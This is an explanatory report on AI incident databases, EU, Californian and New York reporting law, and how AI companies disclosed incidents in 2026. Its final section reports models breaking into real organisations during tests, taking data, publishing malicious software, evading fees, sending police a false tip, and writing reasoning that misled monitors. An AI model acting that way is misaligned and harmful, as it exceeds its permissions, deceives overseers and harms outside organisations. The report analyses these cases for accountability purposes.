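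The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes a pilot study that did measure agreement. The tracker uses language models to classify AIID reports. In the pilot, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read reports on 10 incidents and followed the same instructions as the models. On a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, the reviewers scored only 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU AI Act. Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but the low score for severity is worrying because the reporting laws rely on similar judgements.

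The MIT team then compared eight models with the answers the reviewers had agreed on after discussion. Several matched or exceeded the reviewers' original level of agreement on severity, although that level was low, at 0.31. On the EU risk level, four models did worse than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five of the tracker's taxonomies after the team rewrote the model's instructions. But the team tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents that had revealed the problem, so the model may do worse on other incidents.

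Two other studies found more agreement between a model and people than among the people themselves. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compared how people and a model judged whether incidents belonged under a given topic. For injuries from automated vehicles, kappa averaged 0.56 between people and 0.69 between the model and a person. For chatbots, the figures were 0.68 and 0.81. The paper describes this as a sanity check because it compared only a handful of pairs, and it says one perfect score may have come from leaked labels. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) studied how organisations respond to incidents. Two people labelled 300 records and shared 66% of all the labels that either had used. The model shared 76% with one of them and 81% with the other.

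A good model seems able to classify incidents about as consistently as a person, but either could still be wrong, since a model and a person can make the same mistake. None of these studies tested AIM's combination of filter, classifier and vote, and the OECD's description of its method gives no error rate. This gap matters because the OECD bases policy research on the labels, including *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes.

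The AI Incident Database (AIID) does not try to settle disagreements about classification. It said in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that it offers no "one canonical source of truth" and that reasonable people may classify an incident differently. Its *List of taxonomies* now shows three, from CSET, the Goals, Methods, and Failures project, and MIT, and makes contributors responsible for their own. Its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) requires contributed taxonomies to have definitions clear enough to resolve disputes and categories that describe incidents without blaming anyone.

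In the PocketOS record, MIT's automated classification lists AI as the main cause and files the event under a lack of capability or robustness. An engineer who read about the token might put more weight on the permissions. The AIID can display both views, but only for events its editors have accepted. An accepted incident stays in the archive even if a taxonomy shows that CSET would not have counted it as AI harm.

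### Contesting an entry

A company that objects to an AIID record can submit a response or a further report through links on the page. A response adds the company's side to the record but does not remove the accusation. The archive defines a response as a concrete action taken because of the incident, such as an investigation, a correction or compensation, so a bare denial fits better as a report. The AI Incident Database gives the example of Facebook's account of how an outlet called The BL had used the company's services to manipulate people. The archive credited Facebook with describing the incident and its containment in detail, but noted that it had not explained how it would prevent similar cases.

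Victims may not want their names in the archive at all. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to prefer naming a group, such as "elderly scam victims", over naming an individual, unless the person is central to the event or has chosen a public role in it. A private person could cite that rule when asking the editors to remove a name. The attached articles may still contain it, because editors preserve the full text of their sources.

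The guide gives neither companies nor victims a formal right to appeal an editor's decision. It sets no deadline for an answer and provides no independent reviewer. The AI Incident Database's *Contact and Follow* gives an email address for collaboration and a way to report software bugs. The most formal procedure is in the database's *Terms of use*, which name an agent for copyright complaints and require a statement under penalty of perjury. It can help a publisher that wants its article taken down, but not a company that considers the article false.

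AIM offers less recourse, because the OECD's published method contains no procedure for contesting an entry. In its disclaimers, the OECD attributes any views to the news outlets. A company can ask the newspaper for a correction, but the correction may never reach AIM's entry. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that the software is likely to misclassify later ones as a separate event. A retraction published after a week could therefore leave the original entry unchanged and even create a second one. The OECD plans to accept public submissions and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would give people better ways to correct the record.

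Neither database appears to have publicly documented a case in which it removed or reclassified an entry because a company or a victim objected. It may still have happened, since an editor could settle a complaint by email and change a few words, and the record's history would show the edit but not necessarily the complaint. The OECD's reclassification of its older entries applies a new method to all of them and is not a response to disputes.

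### Accountability, consistency, speed and cost

The AIID is more accountable than AIM. Its records list an editor, and anyone can compare the editor's decision with the published guide. This accountability has limits. Atherton edited the PocketOS record and co-wrote the rules for it, so a company that thought the rules unfair would be complaining to someone who helped write them. The OECD publishes AIM's entries but disclaims their accuracy, the news outlets did not choose the labels, and no named person approved them.

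AIM's software applies the same instructions to every story, but its classifications can still be inconsistent because a model can give different answers to the same question. When the MIT team ran each of its models three times on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same classification 94% of the time on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. Changes to AIM's categories can also alter its labels from one month to the next. The AIID's editors vary too, and their guide lets them depart from its rules when following them would make a record less accurate or less fair. They should explain important departures in a note, which may help readers find out why two similar cases were decided differently.

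AIM is clearly faster than the AIID. Its software runs every day on events one to four days old, while the AIID's speed depends on when someone submits a story and when an editor gets to it. The PocketOS record was probably in the archive within about a week, since the records editors added from May onwards begin at number 1471. But record 1471 concerns the Meta agent that exposed internal data, an incident The Information had reported in March. AIM also adds more records. The AIID had reached number 1812 by November, which suggests about two new records a day since the end of July, compared with AIM's 22.

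AIM analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day, so human editing would be expensive. Even running them all through Atherton and McGregor's final checklist, the "60-Second Check", would take nearly 17 hours, not counting the time to read articles properly or write descriptions. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the AIID, asks the public for donations, so it is unlikely to hire enough editors for this. A sensible compromise would be for software to search the news and for editors to check the entries that name a company or allege serious harm. At 22 entries a day, even a small team could manage that.

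## Who decides when the law requires a report

AI companies usually make the first decision about an event under the reporting laws, so much depends on when those laws require a report and what happens if a company doesn't send one. It is doubtful that the EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems has any practical effect yet, because legislators postponed much of the surrounding law in July 2026.

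### From the event to the first report

Suppose an ambulance service uses AI software to rank emergency calls, which the AI Act classes as a high-risk use. The software ranks a heart attack as minor, the ambulance comes late and the caller dies. The ambulance service is the deployer, and the software company is the provider. *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report the death to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened.

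The provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the harm, or that a causal link is reasonably likely. For a death, suspicion is enough. The Act also sets outer limits, which run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement
- 10 days for a death
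- 15 days for any other serious incident

A provider that confirms the link on day three therefore can't wait until day 10.

The phrase "becomes aware" is ambiguous. A serious incident is by definition one that an AI system led to, so a provider could claim that it wasn't aware of one until it knew its software was involved. If its engineers found the wrong ranking three weeks after they heard about the death, this reading would delay the deadline by three weeks. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the draft didn't appear until September and doesn't define the phrase.

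It is also unclear whose awareness counts, because the time limits run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. Suppose the ambulance service realises on 3 March that the software was at fault, but tells the provider only on 10 March. The report is due by 13 March if the deployer's knowledge counts, but by 20 March if only the provider's does. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* counts from the provider's knowledge when someone has died, which supports the later date.

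A provider that is still unsure of the facts can meet the deadline by sending an incomplete report and completing it later. The Commission's draft recommends this for power cuts and similar disruptions when nobody can tell within two days whether the damage is irreversible.

### The provider's investigation

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. So when a product may have contributed to a death, the company that provides it is the first to investigate the death. The provider must also cooperate with the authority, and under the draft it is expected to answer messages within 24 hours.

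To protect evidence, the Act also requires the provider to inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider doesn't need their permission. The draft extends this rule to any change that could impair the assessment, such as updating the software involved, overwriting training data, switching off monitoring tools or editing logs. In the ambulance case, the provider would want to correct the ranking at once, since the next caller may also be having a heart attack. It could save the old version and its logs, inform the authority and then install the correction.

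This protection has a gap, because the Act describes these duties as coming after a report. A provider that has decided an event wasn't serious can go on updating its software as usual. If an authority later disagrees, the version that failed may no longer exist.

Deployers are a partial check on the provider's judgement. Under Article 26 of the Act, a deployer that finds a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. The authority could therefore learn of the death from the ambulance service even if the provider thought its software was not at fault.

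The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a recall. It must tell the Commission about every serious incident, whether or not it acts. If the incident infringed fundamental rights, the authority also informs the national bodies that protect those rights.

### Whether Article 73 applies yet

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties of those systems' providers and deployers. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical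 devices. The Commission wanted to tie the dates to the availability of technical standards, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so read literally it has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the delay is limited to Chapter III. A policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, lists the reporting duty as in force since that date for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus seems to have brought the duty forward by a year for those products, because the original Act delayed all the related obligations until August 2027 and the new wording delays only three sections of Chapter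 III.

Two other provisions leave the reporting duty with little to apply to. Article 6, which sets the test for a high-risk system, is almost entirely postponed, so a provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. A court might reject this argument because the categories are already written down and anyone can tell which systems they cover.

Article 111(2) is a stronger obstacle. As amended, it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. The Act's bans on certain practices apply regardless. A hiring tool on sale in December 2026 is on the market before December 2027, so Article 73 doesn't appear to bind its provider. The Omnibus's recitals, which explain its purpose, support this reading by allowing such systems to stay on sale "without any additional obligations"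 as long as the design remains unchanged.

Article 73 is therefore best read as formally in force but covering almost no high-risk system now on the market. One possible exception is a system being tested in real-world conditions, which isn't yet on the market. Article 60 of the Act requires serious incidents in such tests to be reported under Article 73.

The effect could last well beyond 2027. If nobody redesigns the system, a private bank that bought a scoring system in 2026 might use it for years without the provider coming under Article 73. For systems meant for public authorities, such as a public ambulance service, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 26, which requires deployers to inform others of an incident, is in one of the postponed sections, so that check on providers does not yet apply.

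The Commission's 2025 draft placed machinery, including factory robots, under Article 73, but the Omnibus moved it to a group of products that have their own safety laws. The Commission must add requirements reflecting Article 73 to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Until then, if a robot puts a worker in hospital, its maker has no duty to report the incident under the AI Act, though other safety laws may require a report.

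The duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk is much clearer. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the chapter on these models has applied since 2 August 2025. The article on fines for their providers began to apply on 2 August 2026.

### Which authority receives the report

The Omnibus created two exceptions to the rule that reports on high-risk systems go to a national authority. The AI Office alone now supervises an AI system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. It also supervises AI systems that are, or form part of, very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in either category report to the AI Office by the same deadlines, and the AI Office forwards the information to the authority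 in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.

If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, it would report incidents to the AI Office. If a Spanish start-up built the same tool on OpenAI's model, the start-up would report to the national authority in the country where the harm occurred. OpenAI would have to report even though it is American, because the EU AI Act applies to any provider that puts systems on the EU market, wherever it is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

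National authorities remain responsible for several sensitive areas even when one company made both the model and the system. These areas include regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

One event may require reports under several laws. Under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, an operator of essential services must send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. The Commission's draft leaves some of these overlaps to later guidance.

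### Deadlines for the most advanced models

For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act requires a report "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, summarises those deadlines, and the table compares them with the ones in Article 73.

| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most advanced models (Code of Practice) |
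|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

The first report on a model describes when the incident happened, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the available evidence. It also covers the provider's response and any action the provider recommends to authorities. If the provider doesn't know something, it has to record that. Later reports add an analysis of the root causes and any related patterns.

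The provider sends updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. If nobody can solve the problem, the AI Office may wait a long time for the final report. The provider must keep its documentation for at least five years. It may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest one.

The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a company to report a doubtful case. OpenAI had doubts about the Hugging Face break-in and the German wiki and decided to report both, but a company that decided not to report would have left no filing to compare with OpenAI's.

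### Deadlines in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. That authority could be the police if a model had helped someone plan an attack that hadn't happened yet.

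New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline. When the governor signed it in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one had occurred. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

When the deadline starts running matters as much as its length. A developer in New York that spends a month deciding whether its model deceived its staff could argue that the 72 hours haven't begun. A developer in California could make a similar argument about the word "discovering", since it may have seen strange behaviour without recognising it as deception. In both states, a short deadline does little to make the company classify what happened any faster.

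### When the company and the authority disagree

Article 73 contains no separate procedure for disputes about classification. If a company considers an event too minor to report, an authority has to discover the event in another way and, if it disagrees, treat the missing report as a breach of the Act.

The Omnibus sets out how the AI Office can pursue such a case for the systems it supervises:

1. It asks the company for information. The company may decline a simple request, but it must answer a formal decision, and it risks a fine if it gives misleading information in either case.
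2. It can inspect the company's premises, copy records and question staff. It can also order the company to explain its system and preserve data. Some inspections need a national court's permission.
3. It sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can respond or offer commitments, which the AI Office can make legally binding.
4. It decides whether the company broke the law and can order changes or impose a fine. The company can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

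These powers would let the AI Office find an unreported incident in a company's logs, but it needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to open a formal investigation. A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision must send the office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, compared with the 15 days the company had to report.

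### Penalties for failing to report

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching most operators' obligations, and €7.5 million or 1% for supplying misleading information. For large companies, the higher figure applies, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million for the first kind of breach. Fines for providers of general-purpose models are also capped at €15 million or 3%.

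The penalty a national authority could impose for a missing report on a high-risk system is less certain. The Act lists the obligations that carry the 3% fine, and Article 73 isn't among them, so the penalty depends largely on the rules each member state adopts. The Omnibus closed this gap for the AI Office by allowing it to fine a company for breaching any applicable provision, listed or not. The providers of two hiring tools with the same fault could therefore face different penalties, depending on who made the underlying model.

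The AI Office can also impose daily payments on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores a binding request. The limit is 5% of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for the company that turns over €10 billion a year. This should make it expensive to withhold logs once an investigation has begun.

SB 53 is much milder. It allows California's attorney general to seek up to $1 million per violation when a large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, fails to report. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face this penalty. The New York governor's office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

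### Who else can report

People affected by an AI system can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 of the AI Act, and the AI Office can also act on these complaints. California allows the public to report critical safety incidents directly. Wei and Heim note that generative AI providers in China must set up channels for users to report problems and must themselves report illegal content to the government.

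Outsiders can add a lot when knowledge of an event is spread across many people. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and US commercial aircraft reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one system. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% filed by others. The regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants, technicians and airport employees.

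AI companies can't rely on automatic monitoring alone. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were technical faults, which customers can usually see. A job applicant rejected by a biased system may see only a polite refusal, so they are unlikely to complain about the AI. An employee of the company using the system is better placed to notice a pattern of biased rejections, but the EU's postponed rules don't yet require that company to tell anyone.

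### What the public sees

A company can comply with Article 73 without the public hearing about the incident. Information goes to authorities, the Commission and, in some cases, bodies that protect fundamental rights, but the provision doesn't require anyone to publish the report. The Act's confidentiality article, in force since August 2025, also requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

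The AI Office must, however, publish its decisions on binding commitments and on breaches of the Act by companies whose systems it supervises, naming the parties and describing the main content, including any penalties. People may therefore learn more about an incident that a company concealed than about one it reported on time. Disclosing less about reported incidents protects the companies that report them, but it prevents other developers from learning from those incidents unless the authority shares the lessons in another form.

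California also keeps individual reports from the public. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law and requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised, combined summary each year from 2027. If only two or three incidents occur in a year, the summary may have to be very vague to keep the companies anonymous.

### Comparing the designs

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven choices. The table applies them to the three sets of rules as they will work once fully in effect, and its entries are interpretations.

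| Design choice | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most advanced models | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: safety learning or accountability | Both | Both | Both, though short reports limit learning |
| Who reports to whom | Providers and deployers to national authorities or the AI Office | Providers to the AI Office | Developers and the public to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident: safety, rights or security | Safety and rights | All three | Safety, and security breaches that injure someone |
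| How far the risk has developed | Actual harm | Actual harm or a serious security breach | Mostly actual harm, plus some deception by a model |
| Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory for frontier developers, voluntary for others |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | The authorities | The AI Office | The state |
| What follows a report | Investigation, corrective measures and possible penalties | Updates, a root-cause analysis and possible penalties | Review and an anonymised annual summary |

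The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two often require opposite designs. People are more willing to describe their mistakes if nobody will punish them, but holding a company responsible requires knowing its name and having the power to penalize it. The EU has tried to combine the two. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* lists early warning, accountability, corrective action and public trust as aims of a single duty, and providers send their accounts of what went wrong to an authority that can act against them.

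This combination makes sense for deaths and other grave harm, which a government can't leave companies to disclose voluntarily. It works less well for doubtful cases, where the company has the most freedom to decide that no report is due. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems, such as a voluntary channel for sharing safety information and a channel for citizens' reports that can lead to audits. In the EU, a voluntary channel could cover the near misses that Article 73 leaves out, such as a wrong ranking that a dispatcher corrected in time.

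## Who decides inside AI companies

Before a reporting law can have any effect, someone inside the company has to notice an event, judge how serious it was, choose what to call it and decide whether to tell anyone outside. In 2026, staff at several AI companies had to do this after their models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests, and they made quite different decisions even though the events were fairly similar.

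### From a transcript to a public report

When a company tests an AI model, it keeps a transcript of the model's written reasoning and actions. There are far too many transcripts for people to read, so companies search them with software. Anthropic began such a search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The search covered 141,006 runs of security tests, and by the next day staff had identified three break-ins.

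The search missed a fourth break-in. Anthropic explained in its 9 September assessment that it had relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, the non-profit evaluator, and found the break-in, which dated from January. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe.

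A model's own reasoning can mislead the software that checks it. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the first three break-ins. The monitors that rely on written reasoning would have missed the one by Claude Mythos 5, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and they rated its actions as harmless. Claude's review of the flagged transcripts might have the same weakness. The scan for internet access doesn't, because a web address appears in the transcript whatever the model writes about it.

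Outsiders notice some events first. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic received an outside tip about another case in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models for purposes outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but this route to the models had already been open for several weeks.

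Staff then must rank what they find, and the ranking depends on what they measure. In July, Anthropic judged that the break-in by Claude Opus 4.7 had the most serious impact, because the model had reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In September it was most concerned about Mythos 5, because it was then assessing how badly each model had behaved. Its colour-coded ratings, which it called subjective, included whether a model had ignored evidence that its surroundings were real, but not the damage to the organisations. Both rankings are reasonable, but a company that used only the second could treat a harmful event as minor because the model had made an innocent mistake.

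Telling the affected organisations is a separate decision from telling the public. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the break-ins, and published its report on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

### What the companies say they disclose

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish safety frameworks, which began as rules about dangerous abilities, such as which ones a model must have before the company adds safeguards. California's SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The law defines these incidents so narrowly that a company can meet this requirement and still have no public policy on break-ins that injure nobody.

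According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company releases each model with a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, and publishes a risk report every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It now also publishes separate reports on model behaviour. An appendix to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), on monitoring the company's internal use of its models, distinguishes checks that review activity afterwards from measures that block an action.

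In September, Anthropic also promised "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". Without such criteria, outsiders cannot tell an event that the company considered too minor to publish from one it preferred to keep quiet.

In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI committed to centralising its incident response and monitoring its models' written reasoning more closely. In September it disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour, according to Fortune. Centralising the process could make decisions more consistent, because one team would compare events that separate research groups might have classified differently. It would also give that team more control over what information the company releases.

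Google did not explain its reasoning until a newspaper had found out about its case. It had not disclosed the event because it did not consider it misalignment, which means a model acting against its developer's intentions because of its own tendencies. Meta's practice is harder to compare. CNN reported in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that Meta had confirmed a break-in, but the confirmation does not show how Meta decides whether to disclose an incident.

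### Who disclosed the break-ins, and why then

In the Anthropic and Google cases, the models were doing hacking exercises in which they had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company. An outside firm, Irregular, ran these exercises. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but the connection was open by mistake, so some models attacked real organisations. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, links the same firm to similar break-ins by OpenAI and Meta models. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment.

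The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in from the victim. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Hugging Face described the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had by then reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Without OpenAI's help, it might have taken people much longer to trace the attack to the company.

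Anthropic had more freedom to stay silent, since two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing and the company had not yet reached the third. It credited OpenAI's disclosure with prompting its own review. Another break-in by one of its models became public through a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for its own test.

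Google was the last company to give an account of its incidents. Its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant AI companies in late July, about seven weeks before Google confirmed the events on 18 September. Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that Google disclosed the events only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google made sure the three companies knew and said the break-ins had caused them no damage.

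| Event | When it happened | Company's public account | What prompted the account | Company's description | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | 21 July | Hugging Face's own disclosure | "Unprecedented cyber incident" | Axios |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July | A review that followed OpenAI's disclosure | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | Anthropic |
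| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | 9 September | Collecting transcripts for METR | Part of a "serious" set of incidents | Anthropic |
| Gemini gets into three companies' systems | May 2026 | 18 September | Questions from the Wall Street Journal | "Mistaken identity" | Bot Mutiny |

### Mistaken identity or misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged its three break-ins to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to a test.) Anthropic had told Claude in the prompts that there was no internet access, so on this account Claude had good reason to treat everything it found as part of the exercise.

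Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. Researchers had edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and rerun it from various points in its transcript. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and classed both as misalignment. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

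Google's explanation resembles Anthropic's first one. As in the Opus 4.7 case, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Heather Adkins, a Google vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini had "acted appropriately" because it stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company. In this respect Gemini differed from Opus 4.7, which went on attacking.

Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, but this is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems. An internal Anthropic research model also stopped when it realised that its target was real. When researchers reran that model from the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, and they concluded that the original outcome might have been luck. Three stops are more reassuring than one, but a model that stopped only half the time would still have a one in eight chance of stopping all three times (0.5³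 = 0.125). Google does not appear to have published a rerun.

Even if Google is right about Gemini, misalignment is a poor test for whether to disclose an incident. The three companies had an intruder in their systems whether the model was reckless or merely confused. Part of the cause was also a testing arrangement that other AI companies used. If someone had noticed and published the May break-ins at the time, those companies could have looked for open internet connections in their own tests two months earlier. As Anthropic's reversal shows, a company may need weeks of research to find out whether a model was misaligned, so making disclosure depend on the answer will often delay it.

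### Whether any law required a report

The table classifies six of Anthropic's cases, including two from its October report. The AIID has recorded the Philadelphia tip and one of the July break-ins as incidents. The table's other answers are interpretations of the definitions.

| Case | AIID | OECD | EU: most advanced models | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 takes user data from a company and deletes records | Incident | Incident | Disputed | No |
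| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious software package that 15 outside systems run | Incident | Incident | Disputed | Probably not |
| An internal research model breaks into a company's application, then stops | Incident, if the intrusion itself counts as harm | Incident on the same condition, otherwise hazard | Disputed | No |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Incident, if the intrusion itself counts as harm | Incident on the same condition, otherwise hazard | Disputed | No |
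| Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | Incident | Hazard, or arguably a minor incident | No | No |
| Mythos 5 queries a state agency's database without paying the fee | Arguable | Arguable | No | No |

The internal research model stopped itself, so its case does not qualify as near harm under the AIID's rule, which requires something independent of the system to have prevented the harm. An editor who wanted to include the case would have to treat the break-in as harm already done. That seems right, since the company had to secure its systems afterwards, but the definition is unclear on this point.

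If the five-day deadline in the EU's Code of Practice ran from 24 July, when Anthropic identified the break-ins, a report would have been due by 29 July. But Anthropic regularly runs these tests before it releases a model, so on Küsters's reading of the AI Act's testing exemption, it may have had no duty to report. Herbosch and Bastians, who considered the Hugging Face break-in reportable, would presumably disagree. Anthropic didn't mention a report to the AI Office in its July account, but it could have sent one without announcing it.

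California's law is easier to apply. Nobody died or was injured, and the losses were far below the catastrophic threshold. The only other category that might apply covers models that deceive their developer. Anthropic found that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions or evade oversight, which is a strong reason to think no report was required.

Other findings about Mythos 5 are worrying, but they don't establish that the model was trying to undermine Anthropic's controls, and the law also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. An analysis of its internal activity weakly suggested that its statements did not always match its internal state, and its reasoning would have misled one kind of monitor. Anthropic would be the first to decide whether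 these findings met the legal standard.

So a developer can have no clear duty under either AI law to report that its model broke into several organisations and took their data. Other laws may still apply, though mainly to the victims. Under EU data protection law, an organisation that learns of a personal data breach generally has 72 hours to tell its regulator. If the data taken in the Opus 4.7 break-in included personal data protected by this law, the company that was broken into would have had to report the breach. It could do so only because Anthropic had told it, and its report might not have mentioned AI.

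### The false tip in Philadelphia

The false tip to the Philadelphia police involved no hacking. Anthropic had instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the instructions did not prohibit filling in forms. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the website did not describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty.

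Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it. It told the police on 7 October, according to TechCrunch and the BBC, or on 8 October, according to its own report. The police called the two-month delay in "detecting and reporting" the event "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip. It then took another nine or ten days to tell the police, and said it had shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete.

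The later part of the delay is harder to justify than it looks. In July, Anthropic had told the hacked organisations about the break-ins within three days, long before it understood why its models had behaved as they did. The police did not need a technical review either. With the date and wording of the tip, they could have found it in their records and made sure no detective relied on it. The website had marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic had no obvious way of knowing that before it contacted the police.

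The police found no sign that anyone had breached their systems, but stressed how serious it was that an AI system had posed as a person with knowledge of a murder. In a statement that Fortune carried, they said technology companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also reported that, in tests, new tools had blocked all the cases it described.

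### "Unintended action" and "incident"

Anthropic published the tip under the heading "unintended model actions" and grouped these actions into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a token or fee restriction on data, and using link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. It considered them much less severe "from an alignment and security perspective" than the break-ins and found they had "minimal real-world impact".

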